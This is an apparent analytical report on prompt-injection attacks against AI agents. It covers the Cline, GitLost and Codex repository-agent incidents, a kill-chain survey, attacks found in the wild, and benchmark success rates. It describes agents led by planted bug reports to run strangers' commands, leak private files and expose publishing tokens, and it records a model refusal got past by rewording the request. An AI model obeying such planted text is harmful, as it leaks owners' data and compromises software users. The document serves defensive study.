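| Cline removed the bug-sorting workflows | Strangers could give text to an agent that ran commands | Future automation, which Cline plans to limit to reading |
| Cline stopped jobs with publishing credentials from using the cache | Untrusted jobs could supply files to release jobs | Harmful code that reaches a release job another way |
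| Cline revoked the old tokens | A thief could use tokens already taken | Theft of other credentials |
| Cline allowed npm releases only with short-lived credentials | A stolen npm token could work for weeks | Theft and use during a release |
| Cline now tests that an old credential no longer works | Staff could mistake an incomplete dashboard for proof | Delay in starting the replacement |

Either of the first two changes alone would have blocked the suspected route. Separating the cache is the more general fix, because it protects the release job however an attacker gets into the less trusted job. Khan had also recommended separate packages and credentials for test releases, so that a stolen test token couldn't update the main product. Cline doesn't list this among its completed changes.

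The short-lived credentials come from a system called trusted publishing. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed credential identifying the workflow, which npm checks before accepting the release. The credential soon expires, so the maintainer doesn't have to store a publishing token or remember to revoke one. If npm had accepted only these credentials for Cline's package, nobody could have used the old token to publish it on 17 February.

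Cline presents trusted publishing as one of its fixes, but Likhith found that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used it. According to npm's documentation, ordinary tokens still work alongside trusted publishing unless the maintainer disallows them, which npm strongly recommends. Plate concluded from the registry's records that Cline had not disallowed them. The important change was therefore to block publishing with ordinary tokens.

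Cline may have had a practical reason for leaving token-based publishing open. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publishing setup per package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers with separate workflows for test and stable releases had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token. Cline published both kinds of release from one package, but its post-mortem doesn't explain why the token was still valid.

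Short-lived credentials are also not enough if the cache remains shared. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 package files belonging to TanStack, a collection of open-source programming tools. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software building, they got code into a release job through the shared cache and took its short-lived credential while the job was running. The malicious packages carried valid records of their origin because TanStack's real release process had produced those records. npm's documentation describes these short-lived credentials as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused", but the attackers extracted one. SLSA's stricter standard requires preventing one build from planting false entries in a cache used by another.

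GitHub made much of this separation automatic on 26 June 2026. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) explains that jobs outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This would have covered Cline's bug-sorting job even if nobody at Cline knew about the risk. But scheduled jobs can still write to the cache, so an agent that reads new bug reports once a night could create the same problem. GitHub has separately proposed letting maintainers deny a job any access to the cache, though they would have to opt in.

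### Injection, design and response

If the token was stolen through the bug-sorting workflow, prompt injection gave the attacker an easy way in. A model that resisted more attacks would have helped, but anyone could file another report and try again. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text in such a workflow is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The TanStack attackers took a similar route from the cache to the release job without using prompt injection.

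The workflow's design deserves more of the blame, especially since warnings were available. By default, the tool that connected Claude to GitHub responded only to people who could change the repository, but Cline had turned this restriction off. Anthropic called this "a significant security risk" in its documentation, *Security* (2025). Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, called it extremely dangerous and described attacks on similar workflows. Underhill (2025) reported those attacks in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* on 4 December, 17 days before Cline added its workflow. GitHub also documented how an unprivileged workflow could use the cache to run code in a privileged one.

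In Cline's defence, Anthropic's documentation advised allowing outsiders only where the workflow had extremely limited permissions, and Cline had limited its permissions on GitHub. Its mistake was to let outsiders use an agent that had unrestricted commands and a shared cache. GitHub shares some responsibility, because its default let an untrusted job affect a trusted one in a way that the permission settings did not show. The problem also extended beyond Cline. Microsoft (2026) found that the same Claude tool could expose workflow secrets, *GitInject* (2026) demonstrated injections against several other workflows, and researchers later found similar weaknesses in agents from GitHub and OpenAI.

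Cline's slow response is its least excusable failure. The planted report appeared 27 days after Khan first contacted the company, and once Cline acted, it removed the workflow in half an hour. Even after the theft, Cline could have prevented the unauthorised release by revoking the right token on 9 February, or by investigating properly when Khan passed on the anonymous warning. It later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that he had been right to question whether it had replaced every token. When it published its post-mortem, Cline was still setting up a formal process for handling security reports, with deadlines and active monitoring of the channels Khan had used.

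## Two later cases in GitHub's and OpenAI's repository agents

Like Cline's agent, agents used by GitHub and OpenAI read bug reports from strangers. In July 2026 the security company Noma Security showed that one such report could lead an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to publish a private file. In November another company, Depi, described how an attacker could use the agent that labelled bug reports for OpenAI's Codex to move towards control of the Codex package. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, and neither company reported in its disclosure that real attackers had used the method.

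### GitLost and the agent that replied in public

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, lets a team describe a repository workflow in ordinary language instead of code. For example, a developer can write that an agent should read incoming issues and reply to them. GitHub then runs an agent such as Claude or Copilot whenever the chosen event happens, and nobody has to approve the reply first.

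In *GitLost*, Levi describes Noma's test of a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and posted a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation (the shared GitHub account that holds a company's projects), including private ones. The researchers filed an issue in a public repository, written as a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. In it, they asked for material from a private repository, which the agent fetched and included in its public reply.

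The leaked material was trivial. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent posted two README files, one private and one public. Noma owned all the repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), so the test shows that the method works but not how many companies are exposed to it. The same request could have made the agent post any other file it could read.

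Levi writes that an attacker needs no credentials or coding skills and only has to open an issue and wait. The attack was slightly harder than this in the main test, because someone or something also had to assign the issue. Levi says an automation did this, while mcp.directory's *GitLost*, a guide from a site about tools for AI agents, reports that the researchers did it themselves. But Levi also found that the attack worked with other triggers, and if a workflow started as soon as anyone opened an issue, the attacker would not have to wait for it to be assigned.

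### The access behind the leak

The attack needed an agent that could read private repositories and write in public. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones. To let it read other private repositories, someone has to supply a token with wider access. The agent can then read everything the token can, unless someone changes a separate setting to restrict it to particular repositories.

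A company might reasonably want an agent to consult several projects, and one token for the whole organisation is less work than a token for each. But giving that token to an agent that also answers strangers is dangerous, because the agent then has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Someone who reviewed only the workflow file could miss this excess access to private code in other repositories. According to mcp.directory, the permissions in Noma's workflow file covered only the workflow's own repository, and the wider access came from a separate token. GitHub documents a way to supply such a token without mentioning it in the workflow file.

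GitHub had designed the product with prompt injection in mind. By default, GitHub runs the agents behind a firewall with read-only tokens, lets them write only the types of output that the developer has declared, and checks those outputs for threats. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company also keeps login secrets in separate containers, out of the agents' reach.

Most of these measures worked as intended but didn't stop the attack. Read-only access was enough because the attacker only wanted to copy a file. The agent didn't need direct access to the token because a trusted component used it on the agent's behalf. It also didn't need to contact an outside server because GitHub published the comment.

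mcp.directory concludes from the published configuration that one rule controlled which repositories the agent could read and another which actions it could take. Neither rule checked whether an approved comment contained text from a private repository. Mellafe Zuvic found a similar gap in toolkits for building agents.

The remaining guardrail depended on a model's judgement, and a small rewording of the request got past it. Accounts differ on which guardrail this was. Expert Insights describes a refusal by Copilot, while mcp.directory describes the scan of the agent's outputs and reproduces settings that name Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Levi says the model stopped refusing, which fits a refusal by the agent's own model better than a separate scan. Either way, the researchers found the rewording by trying variations, as an attacker could.

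### GitHub's response and the dispute over blame

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing tokens between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported shortly after the disclosure that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* and Forkast both report that GitHub did update its documentation. The change probably came after The Next Web's article. Forkast says the new text describes the vulnerable configuration, and that GitHub issued no CVE number, security advisory or public statement. GitHub had not changed the product's code in response when mcp.directory published its guide.

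Several developers objected that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub. They pointed out that the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answered public issues. GitHub's documentation already advised giving agents access to as few repositories as possible. In reply, mcp.directory argues that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that the important question is how many real organisations have set up their agents the same way. It guesses that some have, but it has no count.

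The developers are right that the customer has to create the dangerous combination, which may be why there is no CVE number. But GitHub chose to let the agent read everything its token can read by default, even when the token is broad. If the agent could read only its own repository by default, a developer would have to decide which others it needed.

Software could prevent this leak even if the model doesn't recognise every planted instruction. It could stop an agent from reading private repositories while it handles a stranger's issue, or hold the agent's comments until a person approves them. The Next Web reports that the flaw has no code fix, which is fair for prompt injection in general but too pessimistic about this leak.

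InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) summarises Noma's advice that developers should never treat users' content as trusted instructions, and should clean it or isolate it from the real instructions before the model reads it. Current models can't guarantee that separation. Noma also recommends narrower permissions and limits on what agents can post publicly, which are stronger measures because they would help even if an attacker had full control of the model. InfoQ quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who advises companies to treat everything in the private repositories an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

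Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, wrote in September that there were still no confirmed reports of real attacks. A leak by this route would leave a public comment, so a victim would be more likely to find it than one through EchoLeak or ShadowLeak.

### The agent that labelled bug reports for Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and developers download its npm package millions of times a month. OpenAI used Codex in the project's own GitHub repository, where a workflow had it read new issues and suggest labels. Worty and Madder (2026) explain in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that Depi's scanning product flagged this workflow because it passed strangers' text to the agent. Some of Depi's customers thought the warning was a false alarm because they couldn't believe Codex would have such a flaw.

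Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that the text of each issue went straight into Codex's prompt and that any GitHub user could start the workflow. Cline had made the same two choices. The two researchers published this, their first joint project, in November, after working together for only six months, so OpenAI's workflow was probably still vulnerable well after the Cline incident in February.

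OpenAI's agent, Codex, ran commands inside a sandbox, a protection that Cline's agent lacked. A planted instruction got Codex to run the researchers' commands there, but that alone didn't give them control of the package. To go further, they needed several other weaknesses in ordinary software, including one in the sandbox.

Worty and Madder write that the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for OpenAI's official package, and stress that this was the real package, not a test. Elsewhere in the post, they call it "a potential path" to compromising the package. This more cautious wording fits Antipov's account, in which Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment but did not show that it could release a malicious version of Codex.

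The absence of a malicious release is weak evidence against Depi's claim, because responsible researchers would not publish one. A more important problem is that Depi tested its sandbox escape in a mode that also allowed writing, while OpenAI's public configuration gave the agent a read-only sandbox. Antipov therefore considers the full attack chain unproven against OpenAI's original settings.

GitHub's own changes add further doubt. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes how GitHub altered npm and its workflow system in the months before the disclosure to disrupt attacks on software releases. Since June, GitHub had also restricted writing to the kind of shared storage involved in the Cline incident. Antipov notes that this part of Depi's chain now depends on the workflow's permissions. There is good evidence that a stranger's bug report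 could lead to commands and stolen tokens in a setup like OpenAI's, but weaker evidence that the same person could have reached the published package.

### How OpenAI fixed the workflow

Depi reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which handles security reports and rewards for companies. Antipov writes that OpenAI corrected the vulnerable configuration and replaced the agent in the public workflow with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands. OpenAI initially paid $1,000, and the final assessment was still under way when Antipov's article appeared on 15 November. Nobody had published a CVE number or severity score for the chain. There was no evidence that anyone had tampered with the official package, and users did not need to install a fix.

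Replacing the agent was a better remedy than only repairing the sandbox, because a model can choose a label for an issue without running commands. A stranger can still plant instructions in an issue and may get the model to choose the wrong label, but the model can no longer take the attack's first step, which was running the stranger's commands. The software that receives the model's answer should still accept only labels from a fixed list, because otherwise planted text could affect whatever handles the answer next.

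### Excessive permission and a broken boundary

In GitLost, the agent read a file that its token allowed it to read and posted a comment that its workflow allowed it to post. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, writes that the agent "never did anything it wasn't authorized to do". The attacker obtained private information, but the agent gained no new access, so the agent was another confused deputy.

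The Codex chain was privilege escalation in the traditional sense. OpenAI had not authorized the labelling agent to publish software, and the tokens that Depi extracted in its tests were not in the agent's environment. The researchers obtained them only by escaping the sandbox that was supposed to separate the agent from the rest of the machine.

The two problems need different kinds of review. An organisation can find the weakness behind GitLost by comparing each agent's access with its task. For example, an agent that answers questions about one public project doesn't need to read the company's private code. This comparison would not have revealed the flaw in Codex's sandbox, because the agent officially had no access to the tokens. Finding that kind of flaw requires testing whether the sandbox actually isolates the agent, and checking what else is running on the same machine.

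The defences also can't replace one another. A flawless sandbox would not have prevented GitLost, because the attack didn't require the agent to leave it. Restricting the agent to its own repository would have prevented GitLost, but a similar limit on what the Codex agent could read would not have fixed the flaws in its sandbox. GitHub keeps secrets in separate containers to guard against attacks like Depi's, but this didn't stop Noma's, because the agent could use the token without seeing it.

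The two cases differ less if tools count as permissions, because OpenAI had also given its agent more than its task required. The agent did not need to run commands to label issues, just as GitHub's agent did not need access to private repositories to answer public issues. Removing the ability to run commands protected OpenAI even from sandbox flaws that nobody had found yet.

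## How far documented attacks went beyond the first step

Getting planted text into a model's input is the first step of an attack. In a January 2026 survey, Brodt and colleagues tried to find out how many steps usually follow. They recorded which of seven stages each attack reached in 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026.

They argue that planted text now works like malware, and they call it "promptware". They adapted their stages from the cyber kill chain, a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe how intruders move through a network. Dividing an attack into stages is useful because a defender who can't stop the first stage may still be able to stop a later one.

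### The seven stages

The table shows how the survey classifies the GitHub Copilot flaw that Rehberger found and the calendar invitation that made Google's assistant stream video, both described in earlier sections.

| Stage | What happens | GitHub Copilot | Calendar invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's input | Code, bug report or web page | Invitation |
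| Privilege escalation | The model does something it was trained or told not to do | Bypassing a control | Delaying the action |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text gets the model to find out what it can reach | None | None |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one response | Yes | Yes, in the calendar |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | None | None |
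| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or people | None | Opening Zoom |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Running code | Streaming video |

All 36 attacks include the first and last stages, and 33 include privilege escalation, which here means jailbreaking. The other four stages are optional. Command and control depends on persistence, because an attacker can't keep directing a model that has lost the original instructions. It also requires an application that fetches text from the internet.

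Intruders normally study a network before they break in, but in this framework reconnaissance happens afterwards, when the planted text gets the AI model to list the files and tools available to it. Only one attack in the survey did this, in an August 2024 test. Attackers rarely need to, since they can study a product in advance and write instructions to suit it, as Aim did for EchoLeak. Reconnaissance would be more useful for text planted on a public web page, where the attacker doesn't know which agent will read it.

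The clearest example of lateral movement is Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024. It arrived in an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI email assistant to copy the same text into later messages. Brodt and colleagues explain in a February 2026 essay that the worm spread when the user asked the assistant to draft new emails and then sent them, so each new infection depended on a person.

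### Instructions that stay in memory

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the weaker kind, the planted text stays in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect whenever the assistant retrieves it, so the attack depends on the user asking about something relevant. In the stronger kind, the attacker gets the assistant to save the instructions in its long-term memory, which it adds to every later conversation. The instructions remain there even if the user deletes the original email or never visits the web page again.

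In September 2024, Rehberger demonstrated an attack in which a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data from later conversations. The next month he added command and control by using the saved memory to make ChatGPT check a page the attacker controlled for new instructions. The attacker could then change the attack without having to plant anything again.

The model will see instructions saved in memory every time but may not follow them, so the survey's claim that saved memories guarantee the instructions will be active again is a little too strong. Still, an attacker who succeeds once gets many more chances, and the user may have no reason to look through the assistant's memories. The survey recommends requiring the user's approval before an assistant saves anything to long-term memory, though it notes that people can approve things by mistake.

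Only one other attack in the survey had command and control. In January 2026 the security company Varonis demonstrated Reprompt, in which a link made Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. These instructions lasted for one session. The survey counts this as persistence, although it defines persistence as lasting across sessions.

### Counting the stages

The survey's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but its introduction reports at least 15. Its main table lists 22. The introduction's figure of 15 matches the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

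| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 61% | 3.8 |

Morris II had reached five stages by March 2024, and no attack in the survey went further, including those from the following 22 months. The average number of stages rose mostly between 2023 and 2024 and barely changed after that, although Brodt and colleagues describe a steady increase. The 2023 average is based on only three attacks.

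Lateral movement rose from three of 12 attacks in 2024 to eight of 21 in the last period, and persistence rose from five of 12 to 12 of 21. (The survey's text gives both five and six for persistence in 2024, but its table shows five.) With so few attacks, either change could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the survey is a selection of prominent cases, nearly all of them demonstrations by researchers, so it can't show what a typical attack looks like. Rehberger was responsible for 12 of the 36 attacks. Ben Nassi, one of the survey's authors, worked on three of the nine that reached five stages. Eight of the 21 most recent attacks date from August 2025, the month of the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. Researchers who want to present something new have good reason to add a stage that nobody has shown before, whether or not a criminal would bother to.

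One exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 someone got it to transfer about $47,000, which the survey describes as the first real financial impact of promptware. But this happened in a public contest that invited people to try it, and the winning attempt was the 482nd.

Some of the growth is probably real, because products gained features that made longer attacks possible. An attacker can't plant a false memory in an assistant that has no memory, or open Zoom through one that can't open apps. Seven of the 21 most recent attacks targeted coding assistants, which can often run commands and read login details. The survey is good evidence that four- or five-stage attacks work on real products, but weak evidence that attackers in general are using more stages.

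### How far the comparison with malware holds

The comparison with malware is most useful for planning defences. If planted text will sometimes get through, a company needs to know whether an attack could save itself in memory, spread to other systems or cause serious harm. The survey also shows where research on defences is lacking. It lists many defences against injection and jailbreaking, but only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

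In their essay, Brodt and colleagues compare promptware to Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya, which crippled companies around the world in 2017. Promptware attacks follow a similar sequence of steps but have not caused comparable documented harm. The worms in the survey were demonstrations, and the survey includes no real attack in which planted instructions spread from victim to victim.

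The boundaries between stages are also unclear. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge stages. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks attacks into components, such as the planted text and the route by which data returns to the attacker. It found that one component can serve several stages and one stage can involve several components. The paper treats the kill chain as an optional way to describe how an attack proceeds.

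This affects how the survey classifies the calendar attack. Its table lists the delay until the user's next message as privilege escalation. Elsewhere, the survey discusses the same technique under initial access, as a way around a defence, and an appendix attributes the privilege escalation to persuading the model that it had a new role. For EchoLeak, the table lists the automatic mixing of a stranger's email with company data as privilege escalation. Copilot normally worked that way, so it is hard to call this a jailbreak.

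Persistence affects the totals more. Nine of the 17 attacks with persistence have only the weaker kind, which an attack can gain by arriving in an email or calendar entry that stays where it is. If this kind didn't count, the number of attacks that reach four stages would fall from 22 to 17. The survey also applies it inconsistently. Two attacks used GitHub issues that would have stayed on GitHub, but the survey lists persistence for only one of them.

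The number of stages is also a poor measure of the damage. Rehberger's attack on Devin, a coding agent, has only three stages in the survey, yet it installed malware that let him control the machine remotely. The survey doesn't count this as command and control because he controlled the machine through the malware, not the model. It treats running code as a possible start to a separate, conventional attack. By that rule, the attack on Cline, which became public just after the survey ended, might also have only three stages, although it probably led to the unauthorised release.

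### What PIAtlas classifies instead

PIAtlas, a taxonomy from October 2026, divides attacks up in a completely different way. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify only how an attacker constructs the planted text. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker can keep this request the same while changing six other things:

- how the instruction itself is given
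- where the text appears to come from
- how easily a filter or other check can read it
- what reason it gives for complying
- what situation or role it describes
- what form it demands for the response

Each of these is a class in PIAtlas, and one attack can belong to several. The taxonomy leaves out how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted and how they found wording that worked. It also leaves out most of what Brodt and colleagues study, because reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement belong to an attack's "lifecycle", which the taxonomy doesn't cover. If an attacker saves instructions in an assistant's memory, PIAtlas treats the memory as another route for delivering text and classifies only the text.

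This narrower scope avoids some of the survey's difficulties, because two people reading the same words usually agree about what they contain, but it can't show whether an attack did any harm. Damianakis and Psounis applied their classes to 13 publicly disclosed attacks and found that no attack needed more than three classes. The GitHub Copilot attack used a plain instruction. In many of the 13, the clever part was how the attacker delivered or hid the text, which PIAtlas doesn't classify.

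PIAtlas can help someone check whether a test includes enough kinds of planted text. It reports that several widely used agent tests cover only two to four of its six classes. The kill chain is more useful for deciding what to protect once some text has got through.

### Evidence of criminal use

The survey's demonstrations show what attackers could do. In 2026, several groups searched the web for instructions that attackers had actually planted. They found many, but very little sign that the instructions had worked.

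In April, Google published one of the more careful searches for prompt injections on the web. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for phrases common in prompt injections, then had Gemini judge the intent of the suspicious text, and then had people review the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading because most of the matches were articles explaining prompt injection.

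Much of the remaining text was fairly harmless. Some website owners had planted jokes, and others wanted AI systems to recommend their business or stay away from their pages. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete the user's files. It thought the file-deletion example it examined was unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

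Google's scan found a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no underlying numbers, so it's unclear whether this means dozens of extra pages or thousands. The scan excluded most social media and could miss unfamiliar wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and PIAtlas both repeat the 32% figure, but Google's scan is its only source. Google sells AI assistants and security services, so it has reasons both to reassure customers and to worry them.

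The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found planted instructions on thousands of pages, most of which reused a fairly small set of templates. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the study scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found over 12,000 injections, or about one for every 100,000 addresses. The reuse shows that people are copying each other or using the same tools, but it doesn't show that they are criminals.

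Security companies have reported more clearly criminal attempts. In March, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI system approve it. The report recommends the company's own products. Unit 42 says that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker. The report rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so even a "critical" rating doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

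Other companies found attempts to steal money. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint, which sells data security software, found a page with complete instructions for an AI agent to make a PayPal payment. Another page tried to direct payments to a donation link. Forcepoint thought templates shared across several sites suggested organised tools, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that Zscaler, a cloud security company, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

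The most direct evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July, describes tools advertised from about $150 a month that plant instructions in emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations. The invitations can appear in the victim's calendar even if the victim hasn't accepted them, much as in the attack on Gemini. An advertisement doesn't show that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would read the text that one tool hides in a PDF. Proofpoint also sells email security, so it would benefit if customers feared these tools.

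But Proofpoint also writes that criminals have changed their methods less than many security leaders expected. It suspects they have little reason to attack AI systems on a large scale while deceiving people still works so well.

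## How often prompt injection succeeds in tests

The demonstrations in earlier sections show that attacks can work, but they rarely show how often. Khan and Radware, for example, both reported success in every attempt without saying how many attempts they made. Contests and benchmarks (standard sets of tests) also record failures, but their results vary widely, even for a single model. Published success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, depending on who attacked, how many attempts they had and how the testers counted.

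### Two public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on one of the public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. In this contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants tried to manipulate the agent without its user noticing.

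The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages count every failed idea and early guess as an attempt, so a low one is less reassuring than it looks. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average for one success, and the average participant in this contest made almost 600. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed commercial models. Because they selected these attacks for failing on the closed models, the attacks don't show how often an attack on one model works on another.

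Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute held a larger contest in 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts got a model to break a specified policy. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. The higher success rate of indirect injections is a problem for agents because they spend much of their time reading other people's text and can act on it.

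The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, so the paper must count or average the attempts differently. The 3.4% is close to the newer contest's 3.2%, but that doesn't mean models failed to improve, because the first contest included direct attacks and the two contests used different scenarios and models.

On a selected subset of the 2025 contest, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten attempts. The attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

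### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

An attacker can often try again by sending another email or filing another bug report. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

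The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has ten scenarios and an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If the rate is 1% in every scenario, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each can expect to break about six. If the rate is 10% in one scenario and zero in the other nine, the average is still 1%, but the attacker will break only the weak one. A company that sees only the average can't tell whether it has one serious weakness or a small one in every scenario.

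In the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the 0.5% rate in the public contest. This is probably because the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, while the contest also counted participants' failed attempts. Opus 4.5 still did better on the benchmark than its rivals, with attack success rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reaching 92%.

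### Figures from the companies' system cards

A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and safety. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Success rate |
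|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the same settings | 15 | 8.5% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show that it resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but usually failed eventually when it operated a computer through its screen. A single score would hide this difference, so a company choosing a model needs the score for the kind of work the model will do.

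OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in the first months of 2026. Each figure is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across the kinds of harmful behaviour tested. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is a large improvement between two models released in the same year. But people wrote these attacks months before OpenAI released Astra, so the test doesn't show how well Astra would resist attackers who were studying it.

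Anthropic's models also improved. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the company's June card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts at each scenario. Opus 4.8's rate in coding is higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 might be more vulnerable, or Anthropic might have used a stronger attacker, so comparisons between models on the same card are more reliable than comparisons between cards.

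Direct attacks now rarely work on OpenAI's models. Astra resisted 99.99% of them in the company's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeed more often when they arrive through tools and outside content, as in the 2025 contest.

Both companies have since released newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card, and OpenAI followed with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

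### A model as the attacker

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) used a model instead of human attackers. It simulates 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of 215 scenarios, a user makes an ordinary request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes text to plant in the material the agent will read. Haiku has up to five attempts and gets feedback after each failure. A separate copy of Haiku judges whether the attack worked.

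The attacks exploit vague requests. For example, if a user asks an agent to email a summary to a customer's account manager, the planted text may supply the wrong address. The tests used these attacks on eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without added safeguards.

| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| Three GPT-5.4 models | 63.7% to 72.6% |
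| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Three Gemini 3 and 3.1 models | 78.6% to 81.4% |

These rates are much higher than those in the public contests, partly because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku. They also counted partial successes in the final results. They acknowledge that the percentages are therefore upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of the models, although the selection puts Haiku at a disadvantage in that ranking.

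Outcomes vary even for the same model. An attack had already worked on Haiku in every scenario, but when the researchers ran the full test, Haiku resisted attack in about a fifth of them.

Using Haiku as the judge does not seem to have inflated the rates. GPT-5.4 re-judged 178 of the attempts and agreed with Haiku in 92.1% of them about whether there was harm. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had found none.

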